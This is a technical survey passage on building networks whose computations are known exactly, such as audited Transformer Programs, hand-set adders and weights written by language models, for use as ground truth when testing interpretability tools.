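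The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region would now take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between the regions. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling.

The network with 432 parameters takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. For example, one stores the largest number before the latest input, and another stores how far the latest input exceeds that number. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that make them hard to analyze this way, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

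Keane, a reader of the forum LessWrong, took it up. After a large input arrives, the set of active ReLUs follows a fairly stable sequence, so Keane could combine the remaining steps into a single linear map. The network's state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. This encoding resembles the periodic codes for numbers in language models. Another reader closely fitted the activations of four neurons using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest. Both analyses describe the network's behaviour well, but ARC wants a prediction of its accuracy derived from the weights, which Keane reported getting close to.

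Huang and colleagues decompiled networks with more than 5,000 parameters by a rough count, but 432 parameters are still a challenge under ARC's stricter standard. A program that matches a network on 95% of inputs would not meet that standard. If the network is 95.3% accurate, the program's output could differ from the network's on exactly the inputs that the network gets wrong, and the program would then explain none of the network's errors.

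ARC also set weights by hand, using what it had learned. For two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, a network with every weight equal to 1 or −1 ends with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ in one neuron and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$ in the other, so it always identifies the smaller number. Similar networks score 99.99% on three numbers and 99% on ten, though the ten-number network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16. Because the mechanisms of the hand-set networks are known by design, it is safer to check explanations against them than against the trained networks. However, all the networks in these case studies are recurrent, so a tester who wants to use AlgZoo's transformers would first have to work out their mechanisms.

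## Checking learned programs on every input, October 2026

The Python code of a finished Transformer Program matches its network by design, unlike Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs, but it may still give wrong answers. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, an audit that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for these errors, in some cases by trying every possible input, and traces them through the code.

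The audit covers nine tasks: two forms of addition and the seven RASP tasks that Friedman and colleagues used. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained networks of 48 sizes, each from five random starts, for 2,160 networks in all.

### Correct tokens and correct answers

In addition to the per-token accuracy that Friedman and colleagues reported, Lee and colleagues counted how often the whole answer was right. The table lists the best network for each task, starting with the fewest correct whole answers:

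| Task | Correct tokens (%) | Correct whole answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking (Most-Freq) | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The addition tasks use numbers of one or two digits, and the hints are letters that mark each digit's place. The best plain addition network gets three quarters of its tokens right but almost none of its sums, partly because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong. Another reason is that the scoring for addition and frequency ranking also counts the filler tokens after a short answer, which are presumably easier to predict.

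These are the best networks, and others did much worse. For addition, three of the five reported random starts produced networks that never got a whole sum right.

### Reproducing the earlier results

Two groups of students at Delft University of Technology repeated parts of the original study in 2024. Oosterlaar and colleagues introduced the two addition tasks and searched the wider range of network sizes that the audit later used. Their addition scores cannot be compared with the audit's, because Lee and colleagues first corrected two faults in the data generator, one of which limited the second number to a single digit.

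With the original settings, Oosterlaar and colleagues matched or slightly beat most of the published scores. Their largest gain was on Most-Freq, where 82.39% of tokens were correct, compared with the published 75.69%. In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues got a similar 82.07% on that task but only 64% on the double histogram, for which Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40%. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues suspected that the original study used unreported settings, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 99.67% on the double histogram with the published settings.

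The amount of training data doesn't explain the low score either. Sochirca and colleagues generated between 5,000 and 100,000 examples, and accuracy stayed between 63% and 68%. Lai-Dang and colleagues had a similarly weak baseline of 66.78% on this task, so their smaller training set was probably not the cause. The random start may matter more. In the audit, five networks of the same size got between 32.0% and 97.5% of whole answers right on the double histogram.

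The audit also casts doubt on Adaptive Transformer Programs. The five adaptive networks that Lee and colleagues trained on Most-Freq scored between 60% and 69%, while five ordinary ones scored 81% to 82%. Lee and colleagues' implementation may differ from the original in ways that matter, so these scores don't refute the gain Lai-Dang and colleagues published. But the ordinary networks in the audit scored slightly higher on average than the published adaptive one.

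### A missing answer label

In the audit's histogram task, each input contains one to seven values drawn from six symbols. One network got every answer right on the sampled test set, but a verifier then found that it fails on seven copies of "4". It should answer seven at every position, but it answers six.

In the code, a numerical head counts the 4s and correctly gets seven. The classifier then scores each available answer, but its weight table has columns only for the answers 1 to 6, so the program can't output 7. The table's labels come from the training data, which contained no example with seven equal values.

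A random string of seven values has a 1 in 46,656 chance of being all one value. Training and test sets of a few thousand inputs will usually contain no such strings, so both can easily have the same gap.

Lee and colleagues then took another network of the same size and ran it on every possible input:

$$6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7 = 335{,}922.$$

It failed on 42 of them: all 6 inputs with seven equal values, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which some value occurs exactly six times. The missing label can't explain those 36 failures, because 6 was an available answer. The network was right on 99.99% of inputs, so random tests would rarely have revealed a problem.

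For retraining, they replaced 45% of the randomly drawn examples with inputs that contained large counts. This also gave the classifier a label for 7. All five retrained networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The same remedy did not work for sorting. Five networks trained in the usual way failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. One sorting program turned six 3s into a 1 and five 3s. Adding more repeated values to the training examples raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of examples, only one network had no failures.

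### How a correct program reaches seven

A network that is right on every input may still not use the obvious algorithm. Lee and colleagues traced how one retrained histogram program handles seven 4s. At the first position, the scores for the two leading answers are:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
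| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count of seven favours the wrong answer, 6. The right answer, 7, wins because a later head adds up the counts at all seven positions. The sum is 49, the square of the count, and its weight for 7 is nearly twice its weight for 6.

With only six 4s, the count would be 6 and the sum 36. If everything else stayed the same, answer 6 would score highest by about 8 points. This is only a rough check, because other parts of the program may also change with the input, but it suggests that the program's answer depends heavily on the squared count.

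A hand-written program in the audit needs only one counting head and a lookup table. A tester who assumed that the trained network worked this way would mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting that the count lowers the score for 7.

### Searching for failures with a solver

The verifier is an existing framework called Transformer Program Verification. It uses Z3, a solver that takes a set of logical conditions and tries either to find values that satisfy them all or to prove that there are none. The search works as follows:

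1. The framework translates the network's discrete weights and its classifier into conditions that link the input to the output.
2. It fixes the input length and adds the condition that the answer is wrong. For the histogram, this means that the output at some position differs from the true count.
3. If Z3 finds a solution, the framework runs the extracted Python on that input. If Python gives the right answer, the framework excludes the input and searches again, up to 20 times.
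4. If Z3 proves that there is no solution, no input of that length breaks the stated condition, provided that the translation is correct.

Running the Python exposes false alarms, but it can't reveal a translation error that makes the solver miss a real failure. The condition being checked can also be too weak. For frequency ranking, it ignored the order of tied values, so finding no failures would not have proved the program correct, though the solver did find some.

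Z3 also slows sharply as inputs get longer. For the double histogram, checking inputs of six values took about 100 minutes, and checking inputs of seven did not finish in eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of seven values and found no failures. This was possible only because the task is so small. A task with 16 symbols and 16 positions would have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ inputs.

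For three of the nine tasks (histogram, sorting and double histogram), they ended up with a network that had no known failures. The best addition network got 76.30% of sums right but gave 31 for 19 + 22.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

All these checks cover inputs only up to a fixed length, and success on short inputs doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. In tests by Oosterlaar and colleagues, accuracy usually fell on inputs longer than those in training. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that a fully general check is impossible, because no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer encoder, as theorists usually define it, accepts at least one input.

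Proofs are still possible for some programs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs in C-RASP, the counting language that Huang and colleagues related to their decompiled programs. A C-RASP count is a running total that increases by 1 at each position, up to the current one, where some condition holds. Jiang and colleagues translate these totals into Lustre, a language for programs that process endless streams of data. A tool called Kind2 then tries to prove that two programs accept exactly the same inputs, and returns a counterexample if it finds one.

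One of their examples is recognising balanced brackets. A random search over small programs, guided by 1,000 labelled examples, found a program with 99.5% accuracy on test inputs. They then gave Kind2 a correct reference program and added each counterexample it found to the search. After 21 rounds, the search produced a program that provably agrees with the reference on inputs of every length. This procedure succeeded within five minutes on 15 of 18 languages.

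However, Jiang and colleagues searched for their programs directly rather than extracting them from trained networks. Verifying a decompiled program this way would prove something about the program, but not about a network it matches on only 95% of inputs.

### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

Frequency ranking is the hardest task in the audit to explain. The network must rank values by how often they appear and put tied values in order of first appearance. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1. The best program from the original search answered 4, 4, 1.

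The mistake is in the second position. One numerical head counts the 4s for this position and correctly gets four. The classifier's weight for this count is about −2.15 for answer 3 and −0.36 for answer 4, so the count lowers the score for 3 much more than the score for 4.

Lee and colleagues also examined a program trained on more data, including many more ties. It answered 4, 1, 1. In this program, a head counts the 3s for the second position and correctly gets two. The scores for the right answer, 3, and for each program's actual choice were:

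| Contribution | First program, answer 3 | First program, answer 4 | Retrained program, answer 3 | Retrained program, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the other contributions put 3 ahead of the answer that the program chose, and the count's contribution reverses the order. A linear probe could read either count perfectly, and a tool could correctly label them "number of 4s" and "number of 3s". But these labels don't show that, in the retrained program, finding two 3s lowers the score for 3 and raises the score for 1. To predict a count's effect, a tester also needs the classifier's weights and all the other contributions to the score.

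Singling out the count as the cause is also somewhat arbitrary, because each score is a sum of many terms and subtracting another term of similar size might reverse the order too. Subtracting the count's term is also not the same as removing the count from the network, because later heads and lookup tables may use it.

Each of the two programs has 96 attention heads and MLPs. The first has 2,145 lines of code and the retrained one has 2,022, excluding the classifier weights. Lee and colleagues explained individual answers but did not recover either program's full ranking algorithm. The share of entirely correct answers rose from 16.45% to 57.60% after retraining, but the network's settings and the test data also changed, so the extra ties may not account for all of the increase.

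### What the extracted code loses

Friedman and colleagues describe the extracted Python as functionally identical to the network, but this applies only after every choice in the network has become discrete. Until then, the gates read blends of variables, and the rest of the network may come to depend on those blends.

In one addition run, the soft network, which still used such blends, got 90.50% of sums right after 71 passes through the data. The Python extracted from it at that point got 14.16% right. The soft network was scored slightly more strictly, because its filler tokens also had to be right, so the difference in scoring can't explain the gap.

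If this run followed the usual cooling schedule over its 500 passes, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that point. A gate with scores of 1.0 and 0.7 would read a blend of 56% and 44%, and extraction would discard the 44%. Further training gives the network time to adapt to discrete choices, but this one still ended at only 56.12%. On the double histogram, five soft networks all exceeded 99.89% at some point in training but ended at 32%, 92%, 77%, 97% and 100%.

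A tester should therefore run interpretability tools on the finished discrete network, never on a soft version saved during training. The extracted Python is also worth checking separately, because the check of 335,922 histogram inputs used the discrete networks. Running the Python on the same inputs would take little compute.

### Exact code as ground truth

The extracted code is exact ground truth for what the network computes, even on inputs where the program is wrong. Those wrong answers can be useful for testing tools that explain the network. If a tool correctly predicts the answer "six" for seven 4s, its explanation includes a detail that "this network counts each value" leaves out.

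Claims about the whole network remain harder to check, because the trained algorithm may differ from the one the task suggests, as the squared count shows, and a 2,000-line program may have no algorithm that anyone can state briefly. The retrained histogram networks are probably the best choice for a test, because they have only 16 heads and MLPs each and are correct on every input within their limits. Each would need its own answer key, since five networks that give identical answers may compute them in different ways.

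## Weights set by hand and by language models, up to November 2026

Tracr and ALTA limit a programmer to the number encodings that the compiler supports, but someone who sets the weights directly can use any encoding that a transformer's arithmetic allows. Theorists have long set weights directly to prove what transformers can compute. In 2026 contest entrants began doing so too, followed by language models, and some of their networks store numbers in ways that no compiled model does.

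### Two constructions from theory

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak gave weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity on strings of any length. Their algorithm, which uses even and odd positions, is the one that ALTA handles badly.

Suppose the input has $n$ tokens, including an extra one at position 0, and $k$ of them are 1s. Each position $i$ stores the fraction $i/n$. The first attention layer averages over all the tokens, so every position receives $k/n$, which is the count as a share of the length. An MLP then computes

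$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i+1}{n}\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i}{n}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i-1}{n}\right),$$

which equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The network now only has to find out whether the marked position is even or odd. One head in the second layer gives more weight to even positions and another gives more weight to odd ones. The difference between their outputs is about $1.52/n^2$, with a plus sign if $k$ is even and a minus sign if it is odd.

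For the string 1, 0, 1, $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 2, so the MLP marks position 2 and the difference is 0.095. With 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.0000015. Chiang and Cholak use layer normalization to enlarge it, but normalization can't recover the difference once rounding has removed it. The network therefore needs more precise arithmetic as its inputs get longer.

A year later, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues built a computer from a transformer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. Their network repeats the same layers, as ALTA's does, but its program is part of the input. The program uses only one type of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. Given enough memory, this instruction is enough for any computation.

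The network stores numbers in binary, with one dimension per bit and −1 in place of 0. With four bits, 5 is (−1, 1, −1, 1). Positions have binary addresses of the same form, and attention compares them by dot product. Two identical ten-bit addresses score 10, and two that differ in one bit score 8. Multiplying the scores by a large number therefore makes a head select the match. Ten dimensions can address 1,024 positions, while one-hot encoding would need 1,024 dimensions.

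This code is also easy to probe. Linear regression can recover the number, because the number is a weighted sum of the bits. A yes/no probe can detect any single value, because only that value matches all of its signs. But the weights implement an interpreter, so a tool that analyzes only the weights should find the interpreter, not the program in the input.

### A transformer that adds ten-digit numbers

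Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the paper on looped transformers, maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must use self-attention, write its answer one token at a time, and get at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right. The code that runs it must be generic, so that the network does the addition rather than the Python around it. AdderBoard has separate leaderboards for hand-set weights and trained networks.

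In late February 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 36 parameters. Its author, who competes as alexlitz, explains the design in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The input pads both numbers to ten digits with leading zeros, and the answer always has eleven. The network has two layers and works roughly as follows:

1. The embedding stores each digit as a plain number along one dimension. Other dimensions flag the BOS token, the plus sign and the equals sign.
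2. One head attends only to these three special tokens. It uses ALiBi, a standard way of representing position that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. With a slope of $\ln 10$, each extra step of distance divides the attention weight by 10. The head's output therefore falls tenfold from one digit to the next and starts again after each special token, which supplies the powers of ten.
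3. The network multiplies each digit by the power of ten at its position, presumably in its gated MLP, which can multiply two numbers. A later head averages these products over all the tokens so far, which gives the running sum divided by the number of tokens.
4. Digits of the answer count as negative. Once the network has written a digit, that digit's value comes off the sum, and what remains is the part of the answer still to be written.

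Ordinary softmax wouldn't work for the second step because its weights must sum to 1, so the special tokens' weights would depend on what else the head could attend to. The network instead uses a variant called Softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator. A token with unnormalized weight $s$ then gets about $s/(1+s)$. If $s$ fell from 1 to 0.1, the result would fall from 0.5 to 0.091, a factor of 5.5 instead of 10. To avoid this, alexlitz lowers the scores by 30. That makes $s$ about $10^{-13}$, so the denominator is practically 1 and the decay is almost exactly tenfold.

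The third step gives an average where the network needs a sum. To compensate, a head computes 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens and the added 1 comes from Softmax1, and the network multiplies the candidate digits by this factor too. Both sides of the comparison are then scaled equally, so its result doesn't change.

To choose a digit, the network compares the remainder with the midpoint of each digit's range. The midpoint for 6 hundreds is 650, for example. Two ReLU units give the absolute difference, and the digit with the smallest difference wins. Scaled down to three digits, 347 + 285 gives a running sum of 300, 340, 347, 547, 627 and finally 632. The network then writes 0632:

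| Digit to write | Remainder | Distances to the closest midpoints | Digit chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 632 | 132 to 500, 868 to 1,500 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 632 | 82 to 550, 18 to 650 | 6 |
| Tens | 32 | 7 to 25, 3 to 35 | 3 |
| Units | 2 | 0.5 to 1.5, 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 |

The last row is a tie, which must be broken in favor of the larger digit. alexlitz mentions this only for the final digit, but the same tie arises whenever all the remaining digits are zeros. In 400, for example, the remainder at the hundreds is equally far from 350 and 450.

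The network adds the 7 and the 5 to the same total, where they contribute 12. The extra 10 is already part of that total, so no component detects a carry. A circuit finder that reported a "carry head" in this network would be wrong, though most people would expect one.

The remainder is a layered encoding of the sum, since the network can read the 3 in 632 only after it has removed the 600. It removes digits in the same way as the small GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied. The remainder encodes only the digits of the sum. The digits of the two inputs can no longer be recovered from it, since 400 + 232 also gives 632.

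At the equals sign, linear regression recovers the total exactly, because the number of tokens there is always the same. A linear probe cannot reliably recover the last digit. If the totals run from 0 to 999 and are equally common, a ten-class linear classifier can be right at most 10.9% of the time, by the same counting argument that gave 19% for two digits. A tester can therefore use this activation to check whether a tool recognizes that the network stores the sum but does not give each digit its own direction.

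The network runs in 64-bit arithmetic because the remainder can have eleven digits and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 256. alexlitz doubts that training could find this solution, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic. The network is therefore a poor model of how trained transformers add, but its algorithm and encoding are completely known.

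### Smaller entries and trained ones

By 16 April 2026 the smallest hand-set network had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, down from 311 in late February. These figures depend heavily on the counting rules. The contest counts each distinct parameter once, however many places in the network use it, and does not count fixed position encodings. alexlitz's network has 95 non-zero weights with all its matrices written out, 36 without the identity matrices, and would have about 12 under still looser conventions. The counts measure how briefly someone can describe the weights, not how much computation a tool has to explain.

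Most of the hand-set entries add one column at a time instead of storing the whole sum in one number. Attention finds the two matching digits, and ReLU units detect a carry. Some entries use a position wave with a period of 11, presumably because matching digits are 11 tokens apart in the padded format and so have the same phase. Only two entries, including alexlitz's, list 64-bit arithmetic among their methods.

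Several entries also have a "parabolic" output layer, which usually gives digit $d$ the score $dx - d^2/2$, where $x$ is the stored number. At $x = 7$ the scores for 6, 7 and 8 are 24, 24.5 and 24, so the output is 7. The same formula lets a three-class linear classifier read the counts 1, 2 and 3 from a single dimension. These networks therefore store the number as a scalar, and their own output layer reads it with a linear classifier.

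The two smallest trained networks place the digits on an arc of a circle, which takes three parameters. The smallest network also uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score its answers. A straight cut can separate any one point on an arc from all the others, so a yes/no linear probe can pick out a middle digit, which it couldn't do if the digits lay on a straight line.

These arcs are weak evidence about which solutions training tends to find, because the entrants chose the shape in advance and training only adjusted its parameters. A small parameter count also doesn't mean the algorithm is known. ARC's researchers had trouble fully explaining trained recurrent networks with more than 32 parameters, so a trained adder with 62 parameters would need its own analysis before it could serve as ground truth.

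### Language models that write weights

According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term weight-space programming on 2 November 2026. In this method, a language model reads or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. Their best-known example is a network of 20,486 weights that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the network scored 517. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

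In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) made three new attempts, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They consider the PPO baseline weak because another study reported 679 for well-tuned PPO, although that study may have scored the game differently. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not reproducing a network it had seen.

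Only 815 of the original Breakout network's weights are non-zero. The first layer uses 6 of its 32 units. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights range from the hundreds to 1,000, so its units are almost always fully on or off. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08.

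Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a network Astra had written back into Python. Neither model could run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks. This is better evidence than the 95% agreement Huang and colleagues reached with trained transformers, mainly because of the on/off units. The decision units in Opus 5.5's own Breakout network have weights of only ±3, so they don't always switch fully, and the translation is exact only for boards that can occur in the game.

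The method works much worse when nobody can write a good program. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and training the same architecture gave 97%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) likewise describes written game-playing networks as programs in network form, and reports that a single PPO update removed most of one such network's success. A tester therefore can't count on a little training afterwards to make such weights more natural.

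Goworek and colleagues suggest using networks with written weights to test interpretability tools, as Tracr's networks are used. But the Breakout and digit networks are not transformers. They have two hidden layers of 32 units, with no attention heads or residual stream, so they can't test tools that look for either.

### Written transformers

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had language models write transformers. The language model started from a Python file that defined a small GPT-style network and filled in a function that set the weights. An evaluator reported the network's accuracy on 200 examples, and the language model revised its code, usually 30 to 50 times. The rules forbade training, but the software couldn't fully enforce this, so a second model audited every saved version.

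On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The runs usually found an accurate network early and used the remaining attempts to shrink it. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 in runs with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Most of them implement textbook algorithms. The network for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$. From 12 and 8 it gets (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and then nothing changes, so the answer is 4. One step takes three ReLU units, for example

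$$|A-B| = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A), \qquad \min(A,B) = \mathrm{ReLU}(B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A).$$

The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which is enough for all inputs of up to three digits, including the slowest cases, such as 999 and 1.

Neither Tracr nor ALTA can build this network properly. Tracr and the original ALTA would need a bucket for every number, and the running sums added to ALTA later can't be used as conditions in its rules. The network treats $A$ and $B$ as numbers on a line, which it subtracts and compares. Except where a ReLU switches on or off, a small change in $A$ changes the block's output in proportion, so a gradient-based tool gets a meaningful signal at each step.

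Mehta and colleagues tested how well people could follow the networks by having Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description alone. All the rebuilt networks were 100% accurate on the algorithmic tasks. They had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without the description. The descriptions evidently convey the design as well as the task. But two networks can follow the same description and place its steps in different heads, so a tester should take the list of components from the code that wrote the weights.

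The written networks also handle ordinary English. The best one for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative has three stages. In the first, attention heads pass recent words to 1,515 neurons, each of which detects one hand-written word pattern. In the second, another attention layer checks for an earlier word such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence after it. The third adds up the evidence. The network is cruder than a trained one, but it applies a known method to real text, which Tracr's usual examples don't do. On a harder task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the written networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

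A language model that is free to choose the architecture may not write a transformer. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), three leading models had to write a network that answers four-option science questions, and all three chose a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure. Opus 5.5's first table scored 50.8%, while the two-layer transformers it wrote averaged 36.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

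The table is also easier to check. Removing one line changed about one answer out of 3,530, and each wrong answer could be traced to a particular row. In the written transformers, the facts had overlapping keys, so editing one fact did not reliably leave the others unchanged. Ok and Lee see this as a reason to avoid transformers. For testing tools, the overlap is partly an advantage because trained language models appear to have it too, but a tester would first have to work out how much the facts interfere with one another.

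### Programs inside pretrained models

All these networks are small and separate from any real language model. The most direct way to put a known program in a realistic setting is to insert it into an existing model. This is difficult because a pretrained model's residual stream has no free dimensions, and the program and the model must not interfere with each other.

For Tracr-Injection (2025), Tomás Vergara-Browne and Álvaro Soto wrote three algorithms in RASP, compiled them with Tracr and trained a pretrained language model to reproduce the compiled computation in one subspace of its residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes the method as combining gradient-based training with a projection that clears the subspace. Vergara-Browne and Soto could decode the program's variables from the subspace, so a tester knows where the variables should be and how Tracr would encode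 them. Training can also adapt the weights to the host model's normalization. But the learned weights only approximate the program, as in InterpBench, so a tester has to check how closely they follow it.

Clearing a subspace also removes information from the host. Sah proves that when activations vary in every direction, removing $K$ directions loses at least as much information as the sum of the $K$ smallest variances. Later projects therefore add new dimensions or new layers and calculate the inserted weights exactly.

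Qwenputer, by the engineer Divyansh Agrawal, puts a complete processor into 11 extra layers in front of Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*. A compiler calculated every weight in these layers. The processor passes the official tests for its type and ran 18 million instructions without an error. It can also run the video game Doom, but very slowly. Its working memory is the state of the host model's DeltaNet layers, a kind of recurrent layer that Qwen3.5 uses alongside attention.

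Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, extended this line of compilers to insert a second language model into Qwen3.5-0.8B. The inner model writes children's stories one character at a time, and it occupies 40 layers in front of the host's own 24. Characters arrive as one-hot vectors, and every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit that should switch on when a whole number $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ computes

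$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta).$$

With $\theta = 5$ this gives 0 for $z = 4$, 1 for $z = 5$ and $3 - 2 = 1$ for $z = 7$. It is Tracr's step function without the large multiplier, which is unnecessary for whole numbers. Chawla and Dhiman also had to keep every intermediate value within ±256 so that it stayed exact in bfloat16. They trained the inner model under these restrictions and then compiled it.

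The circuit stores a character in memory by using a one-hot key to select a single row of the DeltaNet state and overwriting that row completely. Eight memory heads use this method to look up which character followed the same few characters earlier in the story.

Qwen and the circuit don't interfere with each other because they are active on different tokens. On ordinary text tokens, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero. On the special tokens that stand for story characters, a flag mutes Qwen's layers. Padding Qwen's matrices with zeros to fit the wider residual stream affects normalization, which divides each vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. For (3, 4) that is 3.54, but for (3, 4, 0, 0) it is 2.5, so the padded vector comes out larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Chawla and Dhiman rescale Qwen's normalization weights to cancel this, so Qwen computes what it did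 before, apart from rounding.

The inner model in LM² has exact weights and known thresholds, but no known algorithm for writing stories. In the runs that Chawla and Dhiman tested, it produced the same characters as a standalone version. It learned its 5.7 million non-zero weights from stories, and nobody has explained why those weights produce good sentences. An interpretability tool could identify every gate correctly and still reveal nothing about how the model generates a story. The processor in Qwenputer is a better reference for checking such tools, because people designed each of its parts for a purpose.

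In both cases, the inserted circuit lacks the host's realism. It has its own layers, produces no output while the host is working, and contains thresholds that no trained model has. A tool could find it just by looking for unusual weights.

Sah's circuits are more closely integrated. They perform arithmetic and logic inside the existing layers of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and of Qwen3.5-4B, but on added dimensions. The same normalization therefore multiplies the circuit's and the host's values by a factor $\lambda$, which can vary more than 250-fold between tokens, so a stored 7 might reach the next layer as 0.14 or as 21.

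Sah's remedy is to store a fixed reference value next to each number. If the reference is 1, the circuit receives 0.02 and 0.14 in the first case and 3 and 21 in the second, and the ratio is 7 both times. The MLP layers can't divide directly, but they can add up many gated units. With $r$ for the rescaled reference and $v$ for the rescaled number, Sah uses the identity

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{SiLU}(-e^u r)\,(-e^u v)\,du = \frac{v}{r},$$

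where SiLU is the smooth activation function in these models. In the network, a sum over a few dozen values of $u$ replaces the integral. A different $\lambda$ changes which units respond most, but hardly changes their total.

On arithmetic with six-digit numbers in bfloat16, the Granite version got 99.17% right and the Qwen version got 100%. Both got 100% when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic, so Granite's errors come from rounding, not the algorithm. These circuits are a better test than Tracr's networks for tools that must handle normalization, which Tracr's networks lack. But the program still has its own reserved dimensions, so it is not in superposition with the host model.

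*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) comes closest to putting a known program inside an ordinary trained model. A Claude agent adds attention heads and MLP neurons, but no layers, to small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. In 54 of the 55 final versions, every original weight is unchanged. One module for multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits has 100 heads and 6,252 neurons, spread over the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. On lengths the agent had never been able to run, the multiplication modules scored 100%, while ordinary fine-tuning with the same budget scored at most about 2%.

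One module, for following walking directions, turns each clause into a move or a turn, tracks the heading, and answers yes if the walker ends up at the start. These modules depend on the host's own representations. To find out which digit or name is at a position, the agent averages the activations for each possibility and builds a linear readout from those averages. The first step of the known algorithm therefore reads features that training produced, in whatever overlapping form the host stores them.

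To protect the host model, nearly every group of added heads or neurons has a gate that is exactly zero unless the prompt has a particular form. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, combined versions with modules for six tasks gave exactly the same predictions as the unmodified models. The gates also make the modules less realistic, because trained circuits are rarely inactive outside one kind of prompt. A tool could detect the module from when it switches on, without revealing how it multiplies. Some of the added parts also run in 64-bit arithmetic inside a 32-bit model, which is unrealistic too.

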